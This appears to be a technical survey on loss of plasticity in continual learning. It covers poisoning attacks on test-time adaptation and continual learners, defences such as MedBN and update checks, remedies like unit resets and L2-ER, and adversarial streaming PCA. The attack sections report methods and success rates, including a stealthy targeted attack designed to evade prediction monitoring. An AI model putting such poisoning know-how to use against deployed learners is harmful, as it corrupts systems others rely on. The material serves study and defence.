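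Adapting to the current estimate helps an attacker who wants a large squared error. Always submitting 10 produces an average squared error of 0.55, but an attacker does better by pushing the estimate further in whichever direction it already lies. The choice λ(θ) = 7.3θ² certifies an upper bound of about 0.71, so the best attack achieves an average squared error between 0.55 and about 0.71.

Bose and colleagues calculate certificates for mean estimation and for linear classifiers defended with added noise or regularisation. They use the certificates to choose how much accuracy on clean data to give up for robustness. In principle, ℓ could be chosen to rise as the rank of a network's features falls, but they do not compute a certificate for that case. They also assume a fixed clean distribution, so the certificates do not cover a stream that drifts while it is under attack.

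### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, studied an attacker who adds malicious images to a batch to make the model misclassify another user's unaltered image as a chosen class. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can see but not change the other images in the batch, and has no access to the training data. They tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200, with 375 trials per setting on ImageNet-C and 750 on each of the smaller datasets. The table gives the range of success rates across methods.

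| Dataset | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | almost 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | – |

With ten malicious images in a batch, the attack succeeded in more than nine out of ten trials on ImageNet-C but usually failed on CIFAR-10-C. The attacker can also try to make the model less accurate on clean images in general. With 10% malicious images, Tent's error rate on the clean images of ImageNet-C rose from 45% to 75%.

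The method that only recomputes the batch normalisation statistics was the most vulnerable in nearly every setting. Its weights never change, so the damage ends with the batch. The attacks' success rates are therefore mainly evidence of distorted statistics, not of lasting damage to the network.

A few malicious inputs can distort how a batch is normalised. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on 190 clean inputs, and equals 20 on ten malicious ones. The batch mean is then 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. After normalisation, the feature is positive only for clean inputs where it was originally above 1. A ReLU unit that follows directly would output zero on 84% of the clean inputs instead of half. This looks like the start of dormancy, but it disappears with the next clean batch.

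*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) defends against such attacks by replacing the batch mean with the median. The paper proves that one extreme value can move the mean by any amount, while the median's shift stays bounded as long as less than half the batch is malicious. In the example, the median is only about 0.07, so 47% of the clean inputs remain positive.

The proof covers only the centre of the distribution. MedBN still calculates the spread by averaging squared deviations, so the ten outliers inflate it about as much as before and shrink the differences between clean inputs more than fourfold. When Park and colleagues used a median for the spread as well, the defence was strong but the model became much less accurate.

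In the paper's tests, MedBN greatly reduced the success of targeted attacks. With Tent on ImageNet-C and 10% malicious images, success fell from 91.5% to 0.4%. With 20% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it fell from 72.4% to 18.4%. But using the median also raised the error rate when there was no attack, from 66.6% to 69.6% on clean ImageNet-C batches for the method that only recomputes statistics. An attack on overall accuracy then added 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 14.8 points under ordinary normalisation.

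Park and colleagues also compared attacking a single batch with attacking every batch, which is closer to the question of lasting damage. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error rate was 28.1% when one batch was attacked and 35.7% when every batch was. The error rate of the statistics-only method, which carries nothing over from one batch to the next, also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%. Accumulated damage to Tent's weights therefore cannot explain the whole increase.

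### Attacks that leave other predictions looking normal

An operator without labels cannot measure accuracy, but can watch for a sudden excess of one predicted class. Many targeted attacks produce such an excess because they also pull similar clean inputs towards the target class. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that an attacker can largely avoid this excess. Their attack is designed to cause errors only on inputs that carry a particular marking and to keep all other predictions close to normal.

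The attacker in this study knows the original model but neither the adaptation method nor the other users' inputs, so it is weaker than the attacker Wu and colleagues assumed. Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of marking, the attack succeeded on 79–96% of marked inputs from CIFAR-10-C and 88–97% of those from ImageNet-C. Nguyen and Nguyen used the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the predicted classes with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the divergence was 0.006 for their attack and more than 0.03 for an earlier one. The attack had a more noticeable effect on the model's confidence on unmarked inputs, which shifted somewhat, and more than it did under a second earlier attack that succeeded far less often.

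MedBN did not stop this attack, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that the median mainly makes effective malicious inputs harder to compute rather than less harmful. The low success rates in the MedBN experiments may therefore hold only for the attacks tested there. A model that averages its weights slowly over time reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to about 13%, but a modified attack raised it to 41%.

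Discarding uncertain inputs does not help much either, because malicious inputs tend to produce confident predictions. Lim and colleagues' selective resets would probably miss this attack, since they respond to predictions that concentrate on fewer classes. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also has reason to avoid collapsing the features, because merged classes would change predictions for everyone.

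### Attacks on old knowledge and on later learning

Most poisoning attacks on continual learners, which train on a series of tasks, try to cause forgetting. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) slightly alters some inputs in a later task, without changing their labels, so that training on that task makes the learner forget an earlier one. The altered share can be small, for example 1%.

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) asked whether poisoning one stage of training can impede learning in a later, clean stage. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 each into ten single-class stages and tested three continual-learning methods. iCaRL stores examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average features. ER-ACE mixes stored examples into later training. DER adds a new feature extractor at every stage and freezes the old ones.

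The attacker knows that the learner will meet the later class. Two of the six attacks need no access to the model and replace either the labels or the images of a whole stage with those of the later class. For example, the learner may first see handwritten 2s labelled "9", and later real 9s with the same label. The other four attacks need a copy of the model. They make small changes to images to move them towards the label of another class (attraction) or away from it (repulsion), either in an earlier stage or in the stage whose learning the attacker wants to block.

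Every setting had ten runs with the attack and ten without. The paper reports a total of 4,480 simulations, although the runs it lists add up to 4,500. The table shows how accuracy on the targeted class changed after the learner had trained on that class.

| Attack | Stage with altered data | Effect on the targeted class |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of labels | earlier | MNIST: down by up to 62 points; CIFAR-10: lower for all three methods, by up to 40% for DER |
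| Exchange of images | earlier | MNIST: down by up to 60 points; CIFAR-10: lower in some cases for iCaRL and ER-ACE, but not for DER |
| Attraction | earlier | DER unchanged; ER-ACE slightly lower in 5 of 8 cases; iCaRL higher in 5 of 8 |
| Repulsion | earlier | DER lower in 4 of 8 cases; iCaRL and ER-ACE mostly unchanged |
| Attraction or repulsion | the targeted stage itself | mostly close to zero |

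The first two rows show that poisoned data can reduce accuracy on a class whose own training data are clean, but the attacker had to replace an entire stage, about a tenth of all the data. Exchanging images also increased forgetting on CIFAR-10, by up to about 25%. The subtler changes to an earlier stage had weak and inconsistent effects on the next one, and sometimes helped. The last row differs because the attacker corrupted the images from which the learner had to learn the class.

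On MNIST, exchanging images did the most harm when the attacker altered the first stage and the targeted class came last, and much less when the two stages were close together. On CIFAR-10, the targeted stage always came directly after the altered one, so the experiment did not test longer delays. Kluss and Bunzel also kept the classes in a fixed order, so the pattern may depend on the particular classes rather than the timing. They leave attacks on small parts of a stage for future work.

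### Lost plasticity or contradictory data?

Kluss and Bunzel interpret the lower accuracy as a loss of plasticity, but contradictory data could produce the same result. iCaRL and ER-ACE keep examples from earlier stages, so mislabelled images can remain in training during the clean stage. Suppose iCaRL's features place 2s at position 0 on a line, 9s at 1 and 4s at 0.8. If half the stored examples labelled "9" are really 2s, their average is at 0.5. A real 9 is then closer to the 4s, so iCaRL classifies it as a 4. The features still separate the three digits perfectly, and correcting the stored labels would fix the error.

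One could tell the two explanations apart by training the attacked learner on another class, unrelated to the exchanged labels or images. If it learned that class as quickly as an unattacked learner, its plasticity would be intact. The study measured only accuracy and forgetting, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

The main results of the other attack experiments also omit the effective rank and the number of dormant units. Wu and colleagues report success and error rates, and Nguyen and Nguyen add statistics of the model's outputs. Park and colleagues examine the features most directly. They plot the features layer by layer, find that malicious inputs stand out in the deeper layers, and measure how far these inputs shift the normalisation statistics.

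The best evidence that deliberate collapse is possible is the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, in which repeatedly shuffling the labels was enough to damage the features. An attacker who controlled all the labels could do the same on purpose. It is unknown whether controlling 5% of them would be enough.

### When can a continual learner still converge?

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines which attacks still allow a learner's error to shrink to zero as the number of tasks T grows, for learners that limit how far the weights move at each task. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays fixed. It is shifted if it moves the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if it adds noise that averages zero. It is bounded if its size per task grows more slowly than T.

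| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | No general guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent, non-shifted and unbounded | No general guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent, of any size | Convergence if the learner verifies its updates |
| Frequent, non-shifted and bounded | Convergence with suitable regularisation |

The first row reflects a difficulty for any learner that must follow change. If an attacker raises the labels by 1 in a tenth of all tasks, a learner that averages over tasks ends up 0.1 too high, however many tasks it sees. It could ignore tasks that look different, but then it would also ignore genuine changes. Hu and Duan prove that for some problems, no choice of regularisation guarantees convergence under such an attack, even if the clean tasks never change.

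The proposed defense against infrequent attacks checks each update. A large update does not prove that its task was malicious. For example, if a poisoned task moves a weight from 1 to 5 and the next clean task moves it back to 1, both updates are the same size. The method combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of all earlier tasks. If the resulting score is unusually high, the learner discards both updates, because the score does not show which of the two tasks was malicious.

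The proof for this defence concerns linear regression in which all clean tasks share the same true weights and the attacker changes only the labels. The final error is then of order

K²/(εT)

where ε is the allowed probability that the check rejects a clean task at some point. With ten poisoned tasks, going from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 makes this bound ten times smaller. If K grows like √T, the bound stops shrinking. Hu and Duan add that when the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that very large values are rare, a stricter check ensures convergence as long as K grows more slowly than T.

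If attacks are frequent but consist of bounded noise, rejecting every suspicious task would leave the learner almost nothing to learn from. The defence for this case accepts all tasks but regularises more strongly along the directions where noise does the most damage. In a special case with unchanging conditions, this gives a smaller error bound than the standard method, whose bound depends on the most sensitive direction.

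Neither proof addresses damage to learned features, because the inputs to the regression stay fixed. In their experiments, Hu and Duan poisoned ten of 100 tasks at random and trained two image classifiers. One used a frozen pretrained network with a new linear layer. The other was trained from scratch, so its features could change. The check detected every attack on both. Without it, accuracy was less stable in the network trained from scratch than in the pretrained one, which Hu and Duan attribute to the lack of pretrained features.

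The check also assumes that consecutive clean tasks have similar solutions. A sudden but genuine change, such as a switch from English to Chinese text, could trigger the check. A learner that discarded the flagged updates would be safe from the attacker but unable to learn the new language.

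## Which changes to the network or its training keep features usable?

Several methods have kept small networks learning on streams where ordinary gradient descent fails. Some replace units that contribute little, some limit how far the weights drift, and others push the features to vary in many directions. One study compared seven training methods on four streams, and only the method it proposed kept the network able to learn on all four.

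Some of these methods can repair a damaged network, while others only help prevent the damage. A penalty on the features changes a unit's weights only through the slope of its activation function. That slope is zero for a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input, so the penalty cannot revive the unit, but a method that changes the weights directly can.

### Resetting units that contribute little

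A new network learns well partly because its random weights give it many different features to build on. Ordinary training supplies this variety only once, at the start. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed, keeps supplying it by replacing a few hidden units at a time. At every update, the algorithm does the following in each hidden layer:

1. Take the usual gradient step and add 1 to each unit's age.
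2. Update each unit's utility score, uᵢ ← 0.99uᵢ + 0.01·|hᵢ|·Σₖ|wᵢₖ|, where hᵢ is the unit's output and the wᵢₖ are its outgoing weights.
3. Count the units that are older than the maturity threshold of m updates. Multiply this count by the replacement rate ρ and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total reaches 1, subtract 1 and replace the lowest-scoring unit among those older than m. Give the new unit random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and set its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

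A new unit does not disturb the network's predictions because its outgoing weights are zero. Its score is also zero, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm could replace it again immediately. In a layer of 512 units with ρ = 10⁻⁵, one replacement happens about every 195 updates. The algorithm needs little extra memory and computation, since it stores two numbers per unit and computes a sum over the unit's outgoing weights.

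ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, checks the network at fixed intervals and resets every unit whose dormancy score is at or below a threshold, so it may reset no units or half a layer at once. Its score also ignores outgoing weights, which continual backpropagation takes into account. Suppose one unit has an average activation of 2 and a single outgoing weight of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Continual backpropagation scores them 0.02 and 0.1 and replaces the first unit sooner, whereas ReDo would reset the second sooner.

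The self-normalised resets method records how many inputs usually pass between a unit's activations, and resets the unit when its current gap would be very unlikely given that record. Suppose the cutoff is a probability of 0.001 and the inputs are independent. A unit that normally fires on half of all inputs is then reset after 10 inputs without firing, and one that normally fires on 1% of them is reset after about 690. ReDo doesn't adjust for how often a unit normally fires. If the other units in the layer fire equally strongly but on half the inputs, the 1% unit's dormancy score is about 0.02. At a threshold of 0.025, ReDo would reset that unit even if it detects a rare but important class.

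All three rules find inactive or unimportant units, but not clones. Two active units that carry the same signal can both score highly, so a layer full of clones may pass every check. Joudaki and colleagues used independent noise in the weights to separate clones, which avoids this problem.

Dohare and colleagues found that continual backpropagation appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely in supervised tests and a preliminary reinforcement-learning experiment. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues concluded more broadly that only algorithms that continually inject diversity keep plasticity indefinitely, and that gradient descent therefore needs a random component.

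### Limiting how far the weights drift

L2 regularisation, or weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Here g is the gradient, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay. Weight decay adds almost no computation and has one setting to tune. Dohare and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, whereas Adam and dropout made the loss worse. Decay keeps weights small enough for gradients to change them, but it cannot revive dead ReLU units on a fixed set of inputs.

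The usual strength of weight decay may also be too weak. The language models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained with λ = 0.1 and still lost plasticity. Over one task, this decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient updates by about 94% at the 5M model's learning rate and by about 60% at the 314M model's lower rate. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2026) in which stronger decay improved plasticity but raised the pretraining loss.

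A variant called regenerative regularisation pulls each weight towards its initial value w₀ instead of zero:

w ← w − ηg − ηλ(w − w₀)

This rule can revive dead units. In the earlier ReLU example, one large step moved a unit from w = (1, 1) and b = 0 to w = (−2, −2) and b = −3, after which it output zero on every possible input. If the unit was initialized at w = (1, 1) and b = 0, and each step moves it 0.1% of the remaining distance back to those values, it fires on the input (1, 1) again after about 1,500 steps. The rule also separates clones, because their initial weights differ.

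Penalizing weights for moving away from their initial values requires storing a copy of those values, and it constantly pulls on useful weights as well as useless ones. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* proposes a looser penalty that preserves the overall distribution of the initial weights, so two weights can exchange values without increasing the penalty.

Shrink-and-perturb combines decay with random noise:

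w ← αw + σε

where α is slightly below 1 and ε is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. Ash and Adams proposed it in 2020 for networks that resume training when new data arrive, and one can also apply it in small doses at every step. With α = 0.999 and σ = 0.001, a weight that receives no gradient does not fade to zero. It keeps wandering around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.022, so a dead unit has repeated chances to become active. Dohare and colleagues found L2 regularisation particularly effective in combination with such noise. The noise also perturbs useful weights, so α and σ need tuning.

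### Rewarding varied features

L2-ER, the regulariser that *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes, adds two terms to the task loss:

task loss + λ‖θ‖² − β · effective rank of the features

where θ contains all the weights. The second term is ordinary L2 regularisation. The third rewards hidden layers whose activations spread over many directions.

The paper justifies this reward by approximating the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures to which it attributes slow learning. For one layer, the approximation is a Kronecker product A ⊗ D, where A describes how the layer's inputs vary and D describes how its error signals vary. The rank of this product is the rank of A times the rank of D. If the inputs span 50 directions and the error signals span 10, the rank is 500. If the inputs span 80 directions instead, the rank rises to 800. The approximation treats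 inputs and error signals as independent, which is correct for deep linear networks with squared error but not for networks in general.

The approximation also leaves out part of the Hessian, so the paper adds the L2 term. This term adds 2λ to every eigenvalue of the total loss's Hessian, but this curvature only pulls weights towards zero, not towards the new labels. A simpler reason to combine the two terms is that effective rank ignores scale. Features can be diverse while the weights grow so large that gradient steps barely change them, and the L2 term prevents this growth.

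The paper compared seven training methods on four streams: Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet, CIFAR-100 with a growing number of classes, and the simulated ant on changing floors. The researchers tuned each method and ran it ten times on Continual ImageNet and five times on each of the other streams.

| Method | Where it lost plasticity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | all four streams |
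| Effective-rank reward alone | all four streams |
| L2 | Continual ImageNet |
| Continual backpropagation | CIFAR-100 |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | Permuted MNIST |
| Spectral regularisation | CIFAR-100 |
| L2-ER | none |

Spectral regularisation keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix near one, but it roughly doubled training time. On CIFAR-100, plasticity counted as preserved only if the network did better than one that was restarted whenever new classes arrived.

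These results weaken the claim that sustained learning needs a random component. L2-ER makes no random changes to the weights, and L2 alone worked on three of the four streams. However, a finite stream cannot show that plasticity would last indefinitely.

L2-ER takes more computation than plain weight decay because it needs a singular value decomposition of the activations. For 256 inputs and a layer of 1,000 units, the decomposition takes on the order of 66 million operations. The researchers reduced the average computation per step by updating the rank term only every few steps, and small samples of activations were enough. The step size for the rank term needed the most careful tuning. For larger models, they suggest applying the penalty only to selected layers or approximating the decomposition.

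### Bounding features with simplicial embeddings

Simplicial embeddings change the network instead of its loss. They divide a layer's outputs into L groups of V numbers and apply a softmax within each group:

z̃ᵥ = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

Each group then contains positive numbers that sum to 1. A lower temperature τ gives the largest entry a larger share of the total. For a group with raw values 2, 1, 0 and 0, the largest entry becomes 0.61 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.25.

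*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* argues that these features cannot vanish, because each group has a fixed sum. This constraint prevents the features from all shrinking to zero, but it still allows complete collapse, since a layer that outputs the same vector for every input can satisfy it. Whether the method prevents collapse therefore has to be tested experimentally.

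Early evidence favours the embeddings. In the shuffled-label experiment on CIFAR-10, they kept the effective rank higher and left fewer units dormant. Another experiment used them in FastTD3, which trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to predict future reward (the critic). On five simulated humanoid tasks with six runs each, adding the embeddings to the actor or to both networks clearly improved performance, while adding them only to the critic helped less. Two groups of 64 entries gave the most stable gains. The effective rank of the actor's features rose, and so did that of the critic's features late in training.

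Agents based on two other algorithms, including PPO, also improved. The method needs no extra loss and did not slow training, but it adds L, V and τ as settings to choose.

### Gaussian features for moving targets

*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* adds SIGReg to the loss of a reinforcement-learning agent. SIGReg, which comes from LeJEPA, penalizes features whose distribution is not an isotropic Gaussian. The paper argues that isotropic Gaussian features help a prediction layer follow targets that keep changing.

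Let φ be the feature vector, w the weights of a linear prediction layer and y the current target. Define Σ = E[φφᵀ] and b = E[φy], so the weights with the lowest squared error are w* = Σ⁻¹b. As the targets change, so does w*. If e = w − w* is the learner's distance from the best weights and training takes infinitely small gradient steps, then

d‖e‖²/dt = −4eᵀΣe − 2eᵀΣ⁻¹(db/dt)

The first term always reduces the error, but only slowly along directions where the features vary little. The second term comes from the moving target and can have either sign.

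When the best weights move, splitting a fixed total variance equally across features minimizes the learner's worst-case lag. Suppose two features have a total variance of 2, and the best weight along each direction moves at speed u. Along a direction with variance v, the learner's weight settles u/(2v) behind the best one. If both variances are 1, the lag is 0.5u in each direction. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, the lags are about 0.26u and 5u.

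The paper also argues that uneven features amplify the second term, and bounds that term by the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. This part of the argument is weaker. When Σ is constant, Σ⁻¹(db/dt) is the velocity of the best weights, w*. Uneven variances don't increase this term if w* moves at a given speed, so the case for equal variances depends on the first term. Equal variances also don't remove the lag while the target keeps moving, because when the error is near zero, the correction shrinks with the square of the error while the effect of the drift shrinks only in proportion to it.

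Features can have equal variances without being Gaussian, but the paper recommends a Gaussian because heavier tails produce occasional extreme values, which can make the error jump. In its simulations with linear predictors, the error fell quickly and almost steadily after each change of target when the features were Gaussian with equal variances. With heavier-tailed Laplace features, the error also fell but spiked often. Uneven variances slowed learning and sometimes prevented full convergence.

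The mathematical result depends on several assumptions:

- The prediction layer is linear.
- Σ does not change during training.
- The total variance is fixed. Otherwise, simply scaling up all the features would speed up the correction.

The theorem covers only the prediction layer, so it doesn't show that the network will learn good features or keep them. The paper relies on SIGReg to keep Σ constant, but Das and Chaudhari found that the penalty can miss substantial dimensional collapse in batches of 256. If the features rotate during training, the prediction layer's weights become outdated even though Σ stays the same.

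### Tests on shuffled labels and Atari games

The paper's image experiment repeatedly shuffled CIFAR-10's labels. The table shows averages over all of training, first without SIGReg and then with it. The Kronecker-factored optimiser uses an approximation of the loss's curvature.

| Optimiser | Training accuracy | Feature rank | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 33.0% → 50.0% | 149 → 263 | 18.5% → 0.4% |
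| RAdam | 29.8% → 42.8% | 149 → 252 | 12.6% → 0.6% |
| Kronecker-factored | 62.6% → 72.7% | 167 → 252 | 7.9% → 0.9% |

SIGReg improved all three measures with every optimiser. But rank does not explain all the differences in accuracy. Adam with SIGReg had a much higher rank than the Kronecker-factored optimiser without it, but was nearly 13 points less accurate.

The researchers also compared several ways of shaping features on ten Atari games, using PQN, an agent that learns to predict each action's future reward. They measured the area under the learning curve, which increases when the agent learns faster or performs better at the end.

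| Method added to PQN | Games improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 90% | +305% |
| Weight orthogonalisation | 90% | +219% |
| Equal, uncorrelated variances (as in VICReg) | 90% | +144% |
| Simplicial embeddings | 70% | +17% |
| Penalty on feature length | 60% | −1% |

The first three methods helped in the same number of games, but SIGReg's gains were larger. Weight orthogonalisation, which keeps weight vectors at right angles, also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of weight vectors in a layer. The weak result for simplicial embeddings may not carry over to the actor-critic agents their developers tested them on. PQN has no separate actor, and changing only the critic helped least in the humanoid experiments.

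SIGReg improved PQN in 51 of the full set of 57 games. The mean gain was 889% but the median was 138%, so a minority of very large gains accounts for much of the mean. With PPO, the average gain on the ten games was only 7.9%, and three did not improve. The researchers suggest that PQN benefits more because it learns from targets based on its own changing estimates.

### Can resets erase useful features?

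Continual backpropagation may replace a unit that contributes little now but will be essential later. Suppose a household robot has a unit that responds only to bedrooms. After 500 updates in the kitchen, the unit's utility has fallen to 0.7% of its earlier value. If the robot makes ten updates per second and replaces one unit every 195 updates, an hour in the kitchen results in about 184 replacements in a layer of 512 units. The bedroom unit is likely to be among those replaced.

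Plain gradient descent might have preserved this unit. If it is in the first layer and inactive in the kitchen, it receives no gradient, so its incoming weights don't change. A reset erases the feature stored in those weights, and weight decay gradually weakens it.

One reply is that dormant units are often unnecessary for current behaviour, since Sokar and colleagues removed them from game-playing agents without lowering their scores. But this doesn't show that the agents would never need them again. Another reply is that losing the bedroom unit is forgetting, which needs its own remedy, such as a replay buffer. Mixing old bedroom images into training would keep the unit active and its utility high.

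The benchmarks barely measure this drawback, because Continual ImageNet scores each network only on the current pair of classes and the CIFAR-100 stream keeps old classes in the training set. A better test would return to earlier inputs after a long absence and measure both the initial error and the speed of relearning.

### Better training scores, but not better generalisation

A remedy can help a network fit new training data without helping it predict unseen data. Ash and Adams trained a network on part of a dataset and then on all of it. The network could fit the full training set, but it did worse on test data than a network trained on everything from the start. Wang, Dai and colleagues describe a chaotic type of plasticity loss with a similar gap between training and test performance.

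The shuffled-label results for SIGReg are incomplete evidence because they give only training accuracy. Continual ImageNet is a better test because it measures accuracy on images the network has not seen. L2-ER and continual backpropagation both kept plasticity on Continual ImageNet. In reinforcement learning, higher rewards show that the agent has improved at its task, though usually in the same environment where it trained.

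### Higher rank without better learning

The effective-rank reward failed on all four streams, which is the clearest sign that varied features are not enough. Results from individual Atari games also support this. In Freeway, SIGReg spread PQN's features more evenly over different directions, raising the measure of evenness from 1.4 to 34 by the end of training, but the agent played worse. The same happened in Pitfall, and with PPO in Atlantis and Venture. The researchers acknowledge that equal variances may be a poor choice for tasks that need highly structured features.

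Wang and colleagues constructed a two-class network that is stuck because its gradient is zero, even though its features have nearly full effective rank. The features have the same average for both classes. A reward for higher rank does not use the labels, so it cannot detect that the class averages match.

Continual backpropagation could restart learning in this network. It replaces units at a steady rate, and a new unit with random incoming weights would generally have a different average response to each of the two classes, so the gradient for its outgoing weight would no longer be zero. ReDo would help only if some units were dormant.

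Advocates of rank regularisation can reply that it only needs to keep a range of features available, since nobody can know in advance which ones the next task will require. This argument supports using it as one part of a remedy, as L2-ER does.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the experiments use small networks, and many change the task abruptly by shuffling labels or rearranging pixels, whereas real data often change more gradually. The Atari experiments are more realistic in this respect, because an agent's data shift naturally as its behaviour improves. The language models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues lost plasticity even on a constant mixture of real text, so artificial task changes are not the only cause. These results show that the problem is general, but they do not show that the remedies work as widely.

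Weight decay has the most evidence of any remedy in language models. All eight models in that study used both weight decay and layer normalisation, a combination that worked on three of the four streams in the L2-ER comparison. All eight still lost plasticity, although the larger ones lost only a little.

As of June 2026, evidence for other remedies was limited. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest, but did not test, unit resets to counter dormant units and shrink-and-perturb to help attention heads that focus too narrowly or too broadly. They also cite two earlier studies. Farias and Jozefiak, who introduced self-normalised resets in 2025, studied a GPT-style model with fewer than a million parameters on synthetic text. Cho and colleagues (2026) proposed a method against both forgetting and plasticity loss and tested it on models with more than a billion parameters, but on only eight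 tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that eight tasks are enough to reveal plasticity loss reliably. Their fitted law predicts that it begins at about 138 tasks for a model the size of their largest.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports no language-model results for L2-ER and notes that attention layers may need a different curvature approximation. The experiments described here with simplicial embeddings and Gaussian features used images and reinforcement-learning agents.

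### Evidence from adversarial streams

None of these experiments tests a remedy against an attacker who tries to collapse a network's features. The closest is a small simulation in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, in which a linear predictor follows a moving target. At every step, the researchers moved the target so that the predictor's error lay along the direction in which the features varied least. Training still converged when the features varied equally in all directions, but the error could grow when the variances were uneven, and it grew faster the more uneven they were. The target depends on the learner's weights, as it would with an adaptive adversary, but the features are fixed and so cannot collapse.

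Resets could even give an attacker a new way to remove useful features. Someone who floods a stream with kitchen images could lower the utility of the bedroom unit until continual backpropagation replaces it. The attacker would need only enough control over which inputs arrive, not false labels or altered images.

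## What can be proved about learning features without the i.i.d. assumption?

Some algorithms provably learn useful features from data in any order. The proofs cover linear features, or algorithms that search through a whole class of representations. They do not cover deep networks trained by gradient descent, so they do not rule out collapse in those networks.

### One direction from i.i.d. data

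The simplest learned feature is a weighted sum v·x of the d raw inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the unit vector v along which the data vary most. If the data have mean zero, v is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. The spectral ratio R = λ₁/λ₂, the largest eigenvalue divided by the next largest, measures how clearly the top direction stands out.

Storing the covariance matrix takes about d² numbers. Oja's algorithm, from 1982, stores only the d numbers of its current estimate. For each new item x, it sets

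v ← v + η(x·v)x

and rescales v to length 1. An item at right angles to v has no effect, and any other item pulls v towards its own line. Over a long stream, the direction with the most variance pulls hardest.

On i.i.d. data this works whenever λ₁ is larger than λ₂. *Streaming PCA* (2016) proves that with suitable step sizes, the error after n items shrinks roughly as 1/n. A ratio close to 1 makes the problem harder. For Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions except the top one, Price and Xun (2024), in *Spectral Guarantees for Adversarial Streaming PCA*, give the number of items needed as about

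(1 + 1/(R − 1))² · d

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, this is 4,000 items at R = 2 and 121,000 at R = 1.1.

If several directions are nearly tied, a learner may not need to tell them apart. *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates* (2026) reports an experiment in which the three largest eigenvalues were 1, 0.99 and 0.98 and the rest were below 0.95. The error included only the part of the estimate that lay along clearly weaker directions. Over 100 trials, Oja's algorithm with a decreasing step size, which is common on i.i.d. data, did about as well as ordinary PCA on the stored data.

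### When the order decides the answer

A falling step size gives early items more influence, which an adversary can exploit. For example, an adversary could present 300 copies of (0, 1) followed by 600 copies of (1, 0). The first axis is the correct answer, with R = 2.

Let the step size in round t be 1/t. The rescaling doesn't affect the direction of v, so we can ignore it. Each of the first 300 items multiplies the second coordinate of v by (t + 1)/t, and together they make it 301 times as large. The other 600 items together multiply the first coordinate by only 901/301, or about 2.99. If the coordinates start equal, the second ends up about 100 times as large as the first, and the estimate lies almost exactly on the wrong axis. In a shuffled order, the first coordinate would typically end up about ten times as large as the second.

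A constant step size solves this particular problem. At η = 0.01, the first coordinate grows by a factor of 1.01⁶⁰⁰ (about 392) and the second by a factor of 1.01³⁰⁰ (about 20), regardless of the order.

The order still matters when the items are not at right angles to each other. Suppose a long run of (1, 0) has brought the estimate exactly onto the first axis, and the stream then ends with 100 copies of (1, 0.1). At η = 0.01, these last items turn the estimate by about 3.6 degrees. Price and Xun prove that once the estimate is correct, later items cannot turn it by an angle whose sine exceeds √(ηnλ₂). In this example, the limit is about 5.7 degrees.

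### What Price and Xun prove

Their main theorem concerns Oja's algorithm with a constant step size and a random starting vector, on n items in any order. No item may be longer than 1/√η, and for a sufficiently large constant C, the step size must satisfy

ηnλ₁ > C log d

ηnλ₂ < 1/(C log n)

The first condition lets the correct direction grow enough to outweigh the random start. The second limits the influence of all other directions. Under both conditions, the sine of the angle between the estimate and the correct direction is, with high probability, at most √(ηnλ₂) + d⁻⁹.

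Both conditions can hold only if R is larger than a constant times log n · log d. For a million items with 1,000 dimensions, log n · log d is about 95. For i.i.d. data, any R above 1 is enough.

A learner rarely knows λ₁ and λ₂ in advance, so Price and Xun run the algorithm with many step sizes in parallel and record how much each estimate would have grown without rescaling. Large growth means the random start no longer matters. They use the smallest step size that produces enough growth, and apply a separate rule to streams that contain one extremely long item. If each number has b bits, the method needs on the order of b²d bits of memory. Its squared error is of order (log d)/R, so a longer stream with the same R does not drive the error to zero.

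They also prove that any algorithm that reads the stream once needs at least d²/(CR³) bits of memory to get a squared error below 1/(CR²), where C is another constant. For fixed R, reaching a very small error therefore takes about as much memory as storing the full covariance matrix.

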